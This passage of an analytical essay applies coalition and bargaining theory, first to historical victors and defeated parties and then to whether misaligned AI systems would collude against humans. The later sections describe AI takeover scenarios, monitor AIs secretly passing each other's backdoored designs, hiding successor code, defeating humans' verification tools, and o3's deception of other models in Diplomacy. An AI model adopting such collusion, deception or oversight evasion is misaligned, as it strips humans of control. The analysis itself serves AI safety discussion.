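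With blocs of 52, 43 and 5, the largest has a majority by itself. It is pivotal in all six orders, so its index is one and the others' are zero. The bloc of 43 has also lost its influence, although it is slightly larger than the bloc of 42 was.

For three blocs, the loser's index is one third if it passes the basic test, *c* > *a* − *b*, and zero if *c* < *a* − *b*. If *c* = *a* − *b*, as with blocs of 50, 42 and 8, the largest has an index of two thirds and the others have a sixth each.

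### Why both victors may court the weakest

The sociologist Theodore Caplow asked in 1956 which two members of a group of three would combine against the third. He assumed that a stronger member can control a weaker one and will try to, and that everyone would rather control two others than one, and one rather than none. He also assumed that allies' strengths add up, and that anyone who tries to force a weaker member into a bad coalition will provoke a coalition against himself (quoted in Shenoy 1978, *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games*).

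If the weaker victor (42) joins the stronger one (48), they control the loser (10) together, but the stronger victor also controls the weaker. If the weaker victor joins the loser instead, it controls the loser within the coalition and the stronger victor through the coalition, so it has a strong reason to prefer the loser. The stronger victor would control both of the others whichever it joined, so it is willing to join either. Both victors therefore approach the loser, and Caplow left open which one the loser would choose.

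The loser, with 10, attracts the victor with 42 because it is too weak to dominate its partner, which also makes it the junior partner. Shenoy turned Caplow's reasoning into an index that divides power according to how many others each member controls. Whichever victor the loser joins gets two thirds of the power, the loser gets one third, and the other victor gets nothing.

In a group with strengths of 52, 43 and 5, Caplow expected no coalition, because the strongest member doesn't need one. He thought only the weakest could improve its position, if it found some other way to persuade the strongest to join it. Shenoy thinks this was a mistake, and in his version the middle member would gain as much from allying with the strongest. If so, a loser that no longer matters may have to compete with the weaker victor for the favour of the stronger.

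### Equal power and unequal pay

Having an index of one third does not entitle a party to a third of the prize. In 1961 another sociologist, William Gamson, proposed that partners expect shares in proportion to what they bring. The 48 would then get 83 per cent of the prize in a coalition with the 10, but only 53 per cent in one with the 42. The 42 would get 81 per cent with the 10 and 47 per cent with the 48. Both victors would prefer the loser as a partner because it would claim a smaller share than the other victor. The loser would get 19 per cent with the 42 and 17 per cent with the 48, so it would join the 42.

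A loser that bargains hard might do better. Any two of the three can win, so if the 42 offers the loser 19 per cent of the prize, the 48 can offer 30 and still keep 70. The bidding could go on until the loser gets about half. It would stop there because a victor asked for more than half would do better to split the prize evenly with the other victor.

But this depends on having two bidders. Suppose the 48 and the 10 hate each other too much to cooperate. The 42 then belongs to every winning coalition. If we recount the six orders without letting the 48 and the 10 combine, the 42 is pivotal in four and the others in one each, so the loser's index drops from a third to a sixth. The bidding also reverses, because the 48 and the 10 now compete for the 42 and undercut each other until the 42 gets nearly everything. Britain held the 42's position between the United States and the Ohio nations.

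### Essential states

In their 1989 book *The Balance of Power*, the political scientists Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose studied states that, unlike members of a committee, can annex one another. They called a state *essential* if it could turn at least one losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. In their model, essential states survive and the others do not.

The result rests on strong assumptions. The total amount of resources is fixed, and everyone knows how much each state has. Any coalition with more than half of the total beats the rest without losses and can divide the losers' resources as it likes. Governments want as many resources as they can get, but they put survival first.

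In the example with 48, 42 and 10, all three states are essential. Suppose the two victors plan to divide the loser, which has 10. The smaller victor must keep the larger one from exceeding 50, because a state with more than 50 could take everything, so the larger victor can gain at most 2 from the partition. The loser can save itself by giving the larger victor those 2 units at once, which leaves 50, 42 and 8. The two weaker states together can only tie with the strongest, so they don't attack it. Neither will help the strongest state against the other, since any further gain would give that state a majority and put its helper at its mercy.

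The loser has survived by giving up a fifth of its strength. In versions of the model where resources stay constant, only this kind of frozen position lasts. Polborn and Polborn note in *Power Consolidation* (2025) that in a 1990 paper by Niou and Ordeshook, a distribution of resources is stable only if one state holds exactly half.

After the first partition of Poland, Russia had 300,000 soldiers, Prussia and Austria had 200,000 each, and Poland had 16,000. Any two of the large powers had more than half of the 716,000 men without Poland, and none of them could reach half with Poland's help alone, so Poland was inessential to any majority. In 1788 the Sejm voted to raise the army to 100,000 men, though Poland never raised that many. With a Polish army of 100,000, Prussia and Austria together would have had exactly half of the new total and would have needed Poland for a majority. Peacetime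 armies are a crude measure of strength, but this may explain why Poland's neighbours feared its reforms so much.

### Why the weaker partner should hesitate

So far the weakest party looks well placed, since both victors may want it as an ally and neither can easily do without it. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, a 2006 working paper published in 2008, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin considered what would happen after the weakest party and its partner had won.

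In their model, the members of a ruling group have different amounts of power. Any coalition stronger than the rest of the group can remove the rest, and nobody can make a binding promise about the next round. Suppose the members have powers of 3, 4 and 5.

If any two of the 3, the 4 and the 5 remove the third, the stronger of the two will then remove the weaker. The weaker partner in each pair therefore refuses to take part, and all three stay in power.

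A group is *self-enforcing* if no part of it can remove the rest and then be safe itself. A group of three can be self-enforcing, but a group of two almost never is, because the stronger can remove the weaker unless the two are exactly equal.

If a fourth member with a power of 10 joins, the 3, 4 and 5 can remove it, because together they have 12. Afterwards they are safe with one another. The 10 can't break up their alliance by offering one or two of them a better deal, because it would be stronger than its remaining partners and would remove them next. This is one way to explain why a coalition that forms against a would-be conqueror might stay together after winning.

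The victors, with strengths of 48 and 42, and the loser, with 10, are in the same position as the parties with 5, 4 and 3. If the loser helps the weaker victor destroy the stronger one, it will then face the weaker victor alone. By this reasoning, a loser that accepts the offer Caplow expected it to receive has misunderstood its own interests.

The argument is weaker for a defeated party than for a junta member. A junta member refuses because it has a share of power to lose. A loser that has no say in anything, or expects the victors to destroy it anyway, gives up little by becoming the next target. A loser living under tolerable terms has more reason to leave its conquerors alone.

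The model also assumes that the larger side always wins. Polborn and Polborn instead assumed that a side of strength *a* beats a side of strength *d* with probability *a*ᵅ/(*a*ᵅ + *d*ᵅ). If α is 1, each side's chance equals its share of the total strength, and as α rises, the stronger side wins more reliably. They found that under this rule two partners may attack a third even though both know they will fight each other afterwards, because the weaker partner has some chance of winning that fight.

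A third party that sees the other two fighting never does best by joining the stronger side. If the stronger side wins, the third party will have to face it, whereas staying out leaves some chance that the weaker side will remove the stronger. So the third party either helps the weaker side or waits, and a very weak third party always waits.

With α at 1, if the loser, with a strength of 10, joins the victor with 42, they have a 52 per cent chance of beating the victor with 48. The loser then has a 19 per cent chance of beating its former ally, so its overall chance is 10 per cent. If it waits and fights only the surviving victor, its chance is about 18 per cent. With α at 2, its chance is 4.7 per cent if it waits and 2.9 per cent if it joins, both worse than the 10 per cent share it would have in the model if all three kept the peace. These figures assume that the survivor comes out of its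 fight undamaged. If the fighting wore the victors down, waiting would give the loser a better chance still.

Polborn and Polborn illustrate their model with the struggle in Moscow after Lenin's death in 1924. Stalin, Zinoviev and Kamenev together kept Trotsky from succeeding Lenin. Stalin then broke with his two allies, and Trotsky did not intervene. Zinoviev and Kamenev turned to Trotsky in 1926, but by then they had lost much of their power, and Stalin beat all three. Trotsky had stayed out of the fight between his rivals and then had to face the stronger survivor.

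A weaker victor that can't persuade the loser to help may try to force it to. Polborn and Polborn show that when the stronger side wins fairly reliably, the middle of three parties can gain by attacking the strongest without an ally. The weakest would have preferred peace, but once the fight has begun it would rather help the middle party than face the strongest later.

### If the defeated can come back

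In both models, losing a fight removes a player for good. Acemoglu and his colleagues need this assumption, because the 4 refuses to help the 5 remove the 3 only because it would then be alone with the 5. The defeated parties in this history often survived, and some came back, as Athens did. If the 3 could return, the 4 could recall it and have 7 against the 5. That would make the 4 less afraid to join the attack on the 3, and the 5 less eager to turn on the 4 afterwards.

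The 5 can see this too, so it has a reason to make the 3's return impossible before it moves against the 4. It may also try to recruit the 3, if only to keep it from joining the 4. The 4 has a reason to protect the 3, but also a reason to destroy it if the 5 is about to recruit it. So once the defeated can return, each victor has a reason to recruit the loser and a reason to destroy it before the other victor recruits it.

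We can estimate how strong these reasons are. Suppose again that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the strength, and that victors with strengths of 48 and 42 are fighting over a prize worth 1,000. The stronger victor wins 53.3 per cent of the time if the loser stays out, but only 48 per cent if the loser adds its strength of 10 to the weaker one. The stronger victor would therefore spend up to about 53 to remove the loser.

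The 48 would also get its 53 if the loser stayed neutral, so it could offer the loser something for neutrality instead. But if it can remove the loser for 20, it will not offer more than 20. The loser's reward for neutrality therefore depends on how hard the loser is to destroy as well as on how useful it would be to the rival. This helps to explain the good offers Manco's successors got in Vilcabamba.

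Time also works against the loser, because a victor must secure the loser's neutrality again in each new crisis but has to remove the loser only once. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes a related cause of war, in which a state compares the cost of deterring a threat with the expected cost of eliminating it. If guarding the loser costs 5 a year and removing it costs 60, a victor that expects to guard it for more than twelve years saves money by removing it.

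Pre-emption becomes more tempting when whoever acts first gains an advantage. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), drawing on Powell, explain that an advantage from striking first works like a large, sudden shift in power, because a state must either strike or let the advantage pass to its opponent. If the weaker victor could arm the loser within a month, the stronger victor would have a month to stop it, even if neither had wanted to act that soon. The loser may be safest if it avoids obvious preparations until its patron can protect it.

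### The closing window

So far all the strengths have stayed constant. Suppose instead that the victors start at 50 and 45 and both double each period, while the loser stays at 10. The weaker victor always has nine tenths of the stronger one's strength, but the gap between them doubles each period.

| Doublings | Victors | Gap | If the loser joins the weaker victor | Points added to the weaker victor's chance |
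|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 and 45 | 5 | It wins, 55 to 50 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 100 and 90 | 10 | It ties, 100 to 100 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 200 and 180 | 20 | It loses, 190 to 200 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 400 and 360 | 40 | It loses, 370 to 400 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 1,600 and 1,440 | 160 | It loses, 1,450 to 1,600 | 0.17 |

If the stronger side always wins, the loser is decisive at the start, can only force a tie after one doubling, and no longer matters after that. After *n* doublings the gap is (*a* − *b*) × 2ⁿ, and the loser stops being decisive when this equals *c*. The number of doublings it has is therefore:

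*n* = log₂(*c* / (*a* − *b*))

Here that is log₂(10/5) = 1. Quadrupling the loser's strength to 40 would add only two doublings, for a total of three. Dividing the gap between the victors by some factor helps as much as multiplying the loser's strength by it. If the victors started at 50 and 49, the loser of strength 10 would have a little over three doublings.

If the loser is growing too, the length of the window depends on the difference between the victors' growth rate and its own. If the victors double every year and the loser every four years, the gap outgrows the loser by three quarters of a doubling each year, so a window of one doubling lasts a year and four months. If the loser grows as fast as the victors, the window never closes.

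The last column of the table assumes that a side's chance of winning equals its share of strength. The loser's help then always has some value, but that value falls by about half with each doubling. By the fifth doubling, the help adds 0.17 of a percentage point to a victor's chance of winning, which the victor might not notice among the other uncertainties of a war.

A small fraction of a large prize can still be worth having. Suppose the prize is always worth as much as the victors' combined strength. At the start, the loser's help is worth 5.0 per cent of 95, or about 4.8. After the victors' strength has doubled five times, the loser is a negligible part of the contest, but its help is worth 0.17 per cent of 3,040, or about 5.2, which is slightly more than before. The victors might still not bother to negotiate for it, since dealing with a former enemy has drawbacks and risks.

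The loser can also regain the power to decide the contest. If the weaker victor multiplies its strength by 2.2 each period while the stronger one still doubles, the victors are at 100 and 99 after one period, and a loser of strength 2 could decide the contest. After another period they are at 200 and 218, and even a loser of strength 10 could not. The loser does best to be ready when one victor is about to overtake the other, but it may have trouble telling when that is.

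### Why the buyer may not pay

A party that is useful now but will soon be negligible has to worry that it won't later receive what it was promised. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions both sides would prefer some settlement to a costly and risky fight. One reason he gave for why states fight anyway is that they cannot trust each other to keep to the settlement.

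Suppose the 42 and the 10 have destroyed the 48 and now hold the prize of 1,000. A war between them would cost each side 100. The 10 would have a 19.2 per cent chance of winning, so war is worth 192 minus 100, or 92, to the 10 and 708 to the 42. Any division that gives the 10 between 92 and 292 is better for both than fighting.

But if the side with 42 promised the loser 250 before the first war, it can now offer only 92, because the loser would do no better by fighting. If that side has doubled its strength in the meantime, the loser's chance of winning falls to 10.6 per cent, and it can insist on only about 6. After two doublings, the loser would lose more by fighting than it could expect to gain, so the stronger side can keep everything.

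The loser can do this calculation before it agrees to help. Powell describes the general problem, which also led the declining victor in the previous section's example to fight early. Once a weak party has become the stronger one, "it may want to exploit its better bargaining position" and break its promise, and it is certain to want to if the shift in power is large and rapid enough. A defeated party that is pivotal for a year is in the same position as the declining victor, except that its leverage during that year is its choice of side.

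Even if the growing party is sincere, its promise is hard to believe because whoever leads it when the time comes will face a different choice, and may not be the leader who made the promise. Slantchev discusses this problem as time inconsistency in the lecture notes *The Causes of War* (2005).

The patron is reluctant to strengthen the loser for the same reason. Powell finds this problem in bargaining over things that affect future power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis or the Golan Heights in the 1967 war, and arms for a loser also affect future power. If the patron, with a strength of 42, arms the loser and raises its strength from 10 to 14, the loser would have a one-in-four chance in a later war and could insist on 150 instead of 92.

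### Making a promise hold

A loser can ask for concessions in advance. In the example, it needs 158 before the fighting starts if it wants 250 and can enforce 92. If it expects the 42 to double twice, it needs all 250. But the 42 hasn't won the prize yet and may have little to hand over. Besides recognition, the 42 can offer other things it already controls, such as releasing prisoners, cancelling debts or withdrawing its troops. The loser should also prefer concessions that are hard to take back, like the walls of Athens.

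Payment in advance moves the risk to the patron, since the loser may take the money and stay neutral. The two can reduce this risk by exchanging help and payment in small steps, so that neither gains much by cheating at any step. This works as long as both expect more steps. If both know which payment will be the last, the patron has a reason to skip it, and the loser has a reason to stop helping before then.

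A guarantor has to be strong enough to enforce the promise and must still care about it when it falls due. Austria no longer cared enough about the promised vote in North Schleswig, and let Germany cancel it. The problem is harder with only three parties. Only the party with 48 is strong enough to hold the party with 42 to its word, and the loser has been asked to help destroy the party with 48. A loser that can choose should therefore prefer an unresolved quarrel or a compromise to a complete victory for its patron.

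The last remedy is for the loser to keep some means of doing harm. In the example, the loser's claim disappears after two doublings because it would lose 100 by fighting. If it would lose only 20, it could insist on 172 at first and still on 36 after two doublings. So a loser that can resist with small losses can defend its share for longer than its size suggests. The patron will want the loser to give up that ability as part of the bargain, and the loser should be reluctant to agree.

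Sometimes a party can make itself more trustworthy by becoming weaker. Polborn and Polborn mention a 2019 paper by Fan that extends the model of Acemoglu and his co-authors so that members can destroy some of their own power. Suppose three parties have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. The weakest won't join the middle party, because the middle party would remove it afterwards. If the middle party cuts its own strength to 3, the two still have 6 against 5, and neither can remove the other once they have won. This lasts only while they remain equal, so it is of little use between a party that grows quickly and one that does not.

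When parties can trust each other's promises, war can sometimes become more likely. Polborn and Polborn point out that if war were costly enough, two survivors might leave each other alone, which would make it safer for them to attack a third party together. A loser and a weaker victor are more dangerous to the stronger victor once they trust each other, so the stronger victor has a reason to act before they reach an agreement.

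## Would victorious AI systems turn to humans? The argument since 2022

A loser gains leverage because its conquerors cannot fully trust one another. If the victors with 48 and 42 could bind themselves to share the prize, neither would have much use for the loser with 10. The victors in the historical cases were governments and commanders who could lie, lose power or change their minds. Since 2022, people who worry about an AI takeover have debated whether AI systems would have the same trouble trusting one another, and so whether any would turn to humans for help.

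The hope rests on a guess that several companies will build AI systems of roughly equal ability at about the same time, and that none of the systems will share human goals. The systems would have no particular reason to share one another's goals either, so each would be an obstacle to the rest, and one might want human help against its rivals. Some people have turned this into a safety plan, in which humans set the systems to check one another's work and reward any that reports a plot. The planners would have an advantage that few defeated parties had, since they would choose how many systems to build and how those systems interacted.

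Most of the argument concerns this earlier period, when people could still switch the systems off. It also matters for humans who have already lost power, because systems that trusted each other enough to seize control together could probably trust each other when dividing the gains.

### Systems that can check each other's promises

The best-known argument that victorious AI systems would not turn to humans takes up two short points in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a long list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than any human, that all want different things. He thinks the obvious outcome is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity", because a party to their arrangements would have to reason reliably about the others' code, and humans can't.

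In his example, people have set two AI systems to check each other. One designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. The other inspects the designs and secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any inspector that let its designs through. A human inspector could not tell whether the commitment was real, but an inspector that understood the designer's code might. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its blueprint, and a sufficiently clever inspector can see that the new system would divide the universe between the designer and the inspector.

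Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, argues that such systems might trust each other without communicating. Reasoning well means predicting the world accurately, and since there is only one world to predict, very capable systems should come to reason alike. Each could then predict the others' decisions from its own. He compares them to two criminals who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi when the police question them separately. A third criminal tells a different story and looks like the liar because the other two, though they have nothing against him, don't know him well enough to predict what he will say.

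Ruthenis also describes how the systems could share the gains. Each would specify its own goals exactly. Together they would build a successor whose goals were a weighted mixture of theirs, and hand it everything they controlled. Humans could not join, because in this scenario they have never learned to specify their goals exactly or to check whether an AI system shares them. One of the systems could teach them how, but that would only add another party to share the gains with.

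A joint successor would remove much of the protection that weak parties have in game-theoretic models. In the model of Acemoglu and his colleagues, the party with 4 units of power refuses to help the party with 5 remove the party with 3, because it would then be alone with the 5, which could eliminate it. If the 4 and the 5 could first build an enforcer that guaranteed each of them a fixed share, the 4 would no longer have this reason to refuse, and the 3 would lose its protection.

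Some defenders of the hope overstate the conflict between AI systems when they reply that two systems with incompatible plans for the universe are playing a zero-sum game. On their view, any alliance between the two would be temporary, and each should be as ready to side with humans against its rival as with its rival against humans. Suppose each system values control of everything at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If humans switch both off, each gets 0. If they remove the humans and toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5, so both prefer the coin toss. They would be indifferent only if each valued its rival's victory at −1, which would make the coin toss worth 0 on average. But the example doesn't show that a system would always choose its rival over humans, who might be able to offer it better odds than a coin toss.

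The trust a conspiracy needs also depends on its size. Suppose the conspirators will split a prize worth 100 equally, a single informant is enough to stop them, and humans give 4 to any system that informs. Two conspirators would get 50 each if they succeed, so each will keep quiet if it thinks there is more than an 8 per cent chance that the other will too. Twenty would get only 5 each, so each must be more than 80 per cent sure that the other nineteen will all keep quiet. If each independently has a 99 per cent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all nineteen do is 83 per cent, which is just enough. If each has a 98 per cent chance, the figure falls to 68 per cent, which is too low, so the plot fails.

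This seems to favour building many systems. But if Ruthenis is right that they would reason alike, either all of them would inform or none would, and each gets more if none does. The systems would also have to believe that humans would keep their promise. A system that saw only an even chance of receiving the 4 would value it at 2, and would keep quiet if it were more than 40 per cent sure that the others would too.

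Yudkowsky offers no proof that superintelligent systems would combine. Critics have asked for a proof, or at least for explicit assumptions, because the claim has led people to dismiss safety plans that use several systems to check one another. He has conceded that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but he asks what anyone could do with them to stop stronger ones from appearing a few months later.

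The ability to make binding deals may also develop gradually. If people handed over control to systems only slightly better at it than humans are, the first AI rulers would still have some of the trouble humans have trusting one another. Other critics doubt that the systems would get the chance to conspire. A company can run an AI system as a service that answers one request and then keeps no memory of the request or who sent it. That might prevent a conspiracy while humans were in charge, but systems that had already taken over would have no reason to keep working that way.

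### A tribesman between two industrial nations

Ruthenis finds these arguments plausible but unnecessary, and thinks they sound far-fetched to most people. His main argument requires only that the strong talk to each other more often than to the weak, and he illustrates it with a story.

Two industrial nations that hate each other arrive in the territory of a pre-industrial tribe, each intending to colonise it. A clever member of the tribe sees that he can sell his knowledge of the land. He visits both sides, gets a rough idea of their quarrel, and tells each some of what the other has told him. Then he picks a side and offers to lead its rival into a trap in return for protection and a share of the prosperity.

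The offer is attractive, and the nation he has chosen considers it seriously. But before its next meeting with him, it meets its enemy many times to argue about how to divide the territory. In one meeting its envoys hint that the tribe dislikes the enemy. This wins them a small point, but it also makes the enemy suspect a trap, so the tribesman's plan is worth less. After several more such hints, both nations know what he is planning, and each knows that the other knows. His chosen side could still reward him for helping it find resources, but its enemy can now make a counter-offer and has far more to give. The nations settle with each other at the tribe's expense.

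The two nations can adjust the terms to suit themselves each time they meet, and he is absent from most of the meetings. They abandon him out of self-interest, not loyalty to each other. Ruthenis sees the same pattern among oligarchs who fear one another but still exploit the same population together.

One reader objected that the colonisers had fought one another, with various tribes taking sides. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised had ended up better off for it. The reader thought outcomes varied greatly and that the choice of ally seemed to matter, though he did not claim that the colonised had generally benefited. His example was the Cherokee, who fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. The Cherokee survived as a large nation, but the United States drove most of them from their homeland in the 1830s.

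Others have used lawyers as a counterexample to the argument about frequent contact. Opposing lawyers speak the same jargon and deal with each other far more often than with any one client, yet they mostly don't join forces against their clients. Yudkowsky replied that lawyers, even acting together, could not casually exterminate everyone else.

The historical cases support Ruthenis on one point and the reader on another. Britain dropped the Ohio nations in talks they did not attend, much as the tribesman's patron drops him. But victors who talk constantly can still fail to agree. In Vienna, the Four met often and kept Talleyrand out for three months, yet came close enough to war to need him. He could use the opening because he knew the other ministers, shared their language and manners, and heard about their quarrels quickly. Manco Inca had none of these advantages when Almagro approached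 him. Humans would probably be worse off than Manco, since superintelligent systems might finish a negotiation before any person knew it had begun.

### Settlements in imagined futures

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, describes a settlement of this kind. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for accuracy but presented the story as one of many possible futures. In one of its two endings, called the race, the leading American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, both build AI systems that secretly have goals of their own, and leaders in business and government trust these systems. The two systems settle their differences, and a system called Consensus-1 ends up controlling the world and kills everyone.

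Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in a critique that people could defend themselves better than this. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered that by then nobody outside the two companies would have systems able to build the defences. He pictures the leading companies buying, squashing or merging with their competitors until only two centres of power remain. If those two make a deal, he writes, "the whole rest of the world gets cut out". Another commenter, abramdemski, doubted that more companies would help much, since they would train their systems on similar data with similar methods.

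The AI Futures Project, which published the original forecast, has since released *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a version in which OpenBrain has two strong competitors only a month behind it. A reader commenting on the scenario describes a treaty that limits one misaligned system, Agent-4, to 25 per cent of the resources of space and another, Deep-2, to 50 per cent. The rest passes through human institutions such as companies and markets, and Consensus-1 enforces the limits with robot police. Humans therefore keep up to a quarter, far more than in the race ending, but only for as long as Consensus-1 upholds the treaty. They could not enforce it themselves, just as Denmark could not enforce the vote it was promised in 1866.

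In another imagined future, the humans split and the AI systems stay together. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) is a set of stories about how AI might kill nearly everyone, written to help people prevent it. In one, two AI systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A minority of humanity, more than a few per cent, accepts them as its new government, partly to be on the winning side. The others resist and lose a war to the systems and their supporters. The survivors live pleasantly for a time while the systems build an economy that runs without people, and then the systems use them as raw material. The systems reward their human allies with comfort, which is easy to withdraw, and never with anything the allies could keep on their own.

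These are stories, not evidence, and their writers chose what the systems would do. They help show what a settlement would have to include, but the systems in them reach one remarkably easily. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges (2021) considers the possibility that bargaining between powerful AI systems breaks down catastrophically. He treats this as an existential risk in its own right and argues that giving each system the goals its makers intended would not remove it.

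So the systems might quarrel without giving humans any opening. *Should AIs Be Encouraged to Cooperate* discusses a scenario in which the first system strong enough to attempt world conquest expects dangerous rivals to appear soon, and kills most humans in its rush to act before those rivals do. Fear of rivals can also lead to violence when the victor in a war considers pre-emption. The paper puts the chance that a leading AI system will want to attempt that kind of conquest within ten years at less than 5 per cent.

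### Who can make a promise that holds?

The fullest exchange on whether an AI system might prefer a human partner took place in the comments under Kokotajlo's post in July 2025. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher on AI risk, wrote that several superintelligences, all of them misaligned, would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. A commenter called GideonF suggested that one of them might do better with humans. If three systems planned to split everything equally, one could offer to help humans defeat the other two in return for 80 per cent of the spoils.

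The system would then be giving up a guaranteed third for a chance at 80 per cent, so it would gain on average if the chance of success were above about 42 per cent. But the other two systems could offer it half and still keep a quarter each. Even if they had to give it 80 per cent, they would keep 10 per cent each, which is better than losing everything. The human offer would then have raised one system's share and left humans with nothing, which is roughly what happens to the tribesman.

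Ruthenis objected that humans could not take part in a genuine deal because they could neither enforce it nor check that it was sound, and the AI system would betray them once they were no longer useful. If they asked for tools to verify its promise, the system itself would supply them. It could exploit flaws in the proof-checking software, or mistakes that people reliably make in understanding proofs.

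Tom Davidson, another researcher on AI risk, asked why the systems would deal only with each other. He argued that one faction that went over to the humans could expose all the others, and that humans could make their offers openly. He also thought humans could make more credible commitments, because they have courts and laws that they intend to keep. Systems plotting a takeover would be breaking the law and lying, so they would have little reason to trust one another. He compared them to revolutionaries who turn on their own side after destroying the rule of law, and to countries where one coup follows another.

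Finnveden supported offering deals to AI systems but doubted that this would reliably prevent a takeover. He put the odds below 50% that humans would credibly offer a large share of all future resources, even if doing so would save them. Davidson replied that a smaller offer might be enough if a system valued each additional star less than the one before, and that only a few people would have to agree to provide it. Finnveden answered that a few people could hardly give an AI system legal rights that nobody would later revoke, or weapons to punish a broken promise. A system with modest wants might accept a large sum in cryptocurrency, but he was mainly worried about systems that wanted as much as they could get.

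His main answer to Davidson was that the systems need not rely on promises, because they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. He added that if someone showed this to be very difficult, he would think a coordinated takeover meaningfully less likely. Davidson accepted that very capable systems would eventually become good at such deals and that humans might never get round to making them, but he pointed out that humans could also set up arrangements in which both sides kept some power.

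The Vienna settlement is an example of what Finnveden had in mind, at least as Slantchev interprets it. The powers drew the map so that those able to overturn it had gained too much from it to want to. But their relative strength changed slowly. If one AI faction could double its strength in months while another took a year, a division that kept both safe at first might not do so for long. The faction that expected to fall behind would have the same reason to fight early as the declining victor in Phillips and Wolford's model. A joint successor would solve this problem, but the systems would first have to trust each other enough to hand over their resources, and one might sabotage the successor while they were building it.

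Davidson's strongest argument applies only before a takeover, while humans have functioning courts and can pay what they promise. Afterwards, courts would operate only if the AI systems allowed it, so humans would lose this advantage just when they needed it. The conspirators' distrust of one another might last longer, and a faction that had fallen out with its partners might then want human help even though humans could guarantee nothing in return, as Thebes did when it approached Athens.

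Humans may also have trouble making credible promises before a takeover. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, described an amnesty under which a misaligned AI system that turned itself in would get much of what it wanted, such as a million paperclips or its own data centre. He reported that Kokotajlo worried more about whether humans would keep their side of the deal than about whether the systems would accept it. AI systems had no legal rights, and a frightened public might not let a system keep running after it had confessed to being misaligned. Kokotajlo wanted someone important to set up a framework to make such deals binding.

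An informant would also need to convince people. Finnveden expected that once AI systems passed some level of ability, humans could no longer judge which one was telling the truth about the others. Davidson thought that some evidence would remain easy to understand, such as a system's attempt to copy itself out of the company's computers. He conceded that plotters might therefore choose plans too complicated for an informant to explain, but that would at least rule out some of their options.

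### Protection from those who fear being next

A strong faction might protect humans without wanting anything from them. Alexander suggested this when he asked why Native Americans still have some land and rights, although the rest of the United States could easily take them. Part of his answer was that if the government stripped Native Americans of their rights, other minorities would fear they were next, so they all have a reason to oppose it. The government could easily overpower one group but would find it harder to overpower all of them together.

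Weaker AI systems would have reason to object if stronger ones set out to destroy humans. Suppose three systems have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, and humans have almost none. If the two strongest systems destroy the humans to take their resources, the weakest may wonder whether it will be next. It might insist on a rule that no party may destroy another, even if it cared nothing for people. Similar reasoning keeps a self-enforcing group together, except that here the protected party need not be pivotal.

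Alexander called this the wild card and saw that its main weakness was that humans might be so obviously different from AI systems that the systems could agree to kill them without any faction fearing for itself. A rule against attacking other AI systems would protect the three just as well as a rule against attacking anyone. Similarly, when the United States took the Ohio nations' land, Britain could treat those nations as an exception and not conclude that its own provinces would be next.

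The number of factions matters too. Kokotajlo, whom Alexander interviewed for the piece, expected three to ten companies to be able to train the largest models. If all copies of one company's model shared the same goals, they might act together like an ant colony. They would then have little need for the laws that let millions of individuals live together, and their deals with other factions would be more like treaties between states. If every copy had its own goals, there would be more and smaller factions, and a better chance of a rule that happened to include humans. Kokotajlo was not very enthusiastic about deliberately making the systems more varied, because the benefit depended on a long chain of assumptions. He saw about a 5 per cent chance that the systems would keep something like existing law and that people would live under it as a poor minority.

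### Language models in games of alliance

Nobody can test how superintelligent systems would treat one another, but people have watched present-day language models form alliances in games. In June 2025 Alex Duffy of Every, a technology publication, reported on a series of Diplomacy matches between such models. In this board game, seven powers compete for 34 supply centres in Europe. Players negotiate by message and then all move at once. Their promises are not binding, and the first to hold 18 centres wins.

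Duffy drew the players from a pool of eighteen models. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, largely because it deceived the others, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only other model to win. In one match, Gemini was close to winning when o3 organised a secret coalition against it. o3 won over Gemini's ally, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow. Then o3 eliminated Claude and won. Claude was in much the same position as a pivotal loser abandoned by its patron, since it was useful enough to recruit but was given a promise nobody could keep.

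The match shows that current models can recruit a partner against the leader and then drop it. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because Duffy ran only a few matches and their outcomes vary widely. The rules also allow only one winner, so every alliance has to end in betrayal. Two AI systems that could divide the world between them would not have that reason to turn on each other.

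Lech Mazur's Elimination Game, also from 2025, gives defeated players some power. Eight models talk in public and in private pairs, then vote out one player each round until two are left. The six eliminated players then choose the winner. A model that betrays its allies may lose their votes in the final, so it has a reason to treat the players it removes well. Defeated parties seldom have such a vote. The eliminated players have one only because Mazur wrote it into the rules and his program enforces it, and the victors in a takeover would not have to grant one.

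Both games used models that learned from human writing, which is full of stories about loyalty and betrayal, so the models may be imitating people. The models also had to judge one another by their messages, as people do. Neither game let a player inspect another's code or build a joint successor, so the results cannot show whether systems with those abilities would still need an outsider's help. Outside games, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that large numbers of AI agents had cooperated without permission, though they all belonged to one company, not to rival factions.

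## What humans would still have to offer, and when it would stop counting

AI systems that fell out with one another would turn to people only if people had something the systems lacked, and what people could offer would depend on how far a takeover had gone. Before a takeover, people own the computers, make the laws and can reward a system that exposes the others. While control is contested, some systems have escaped but still depend on electricity and chips that people produce. After defeat, people have only what the victors leave them or cannot take.

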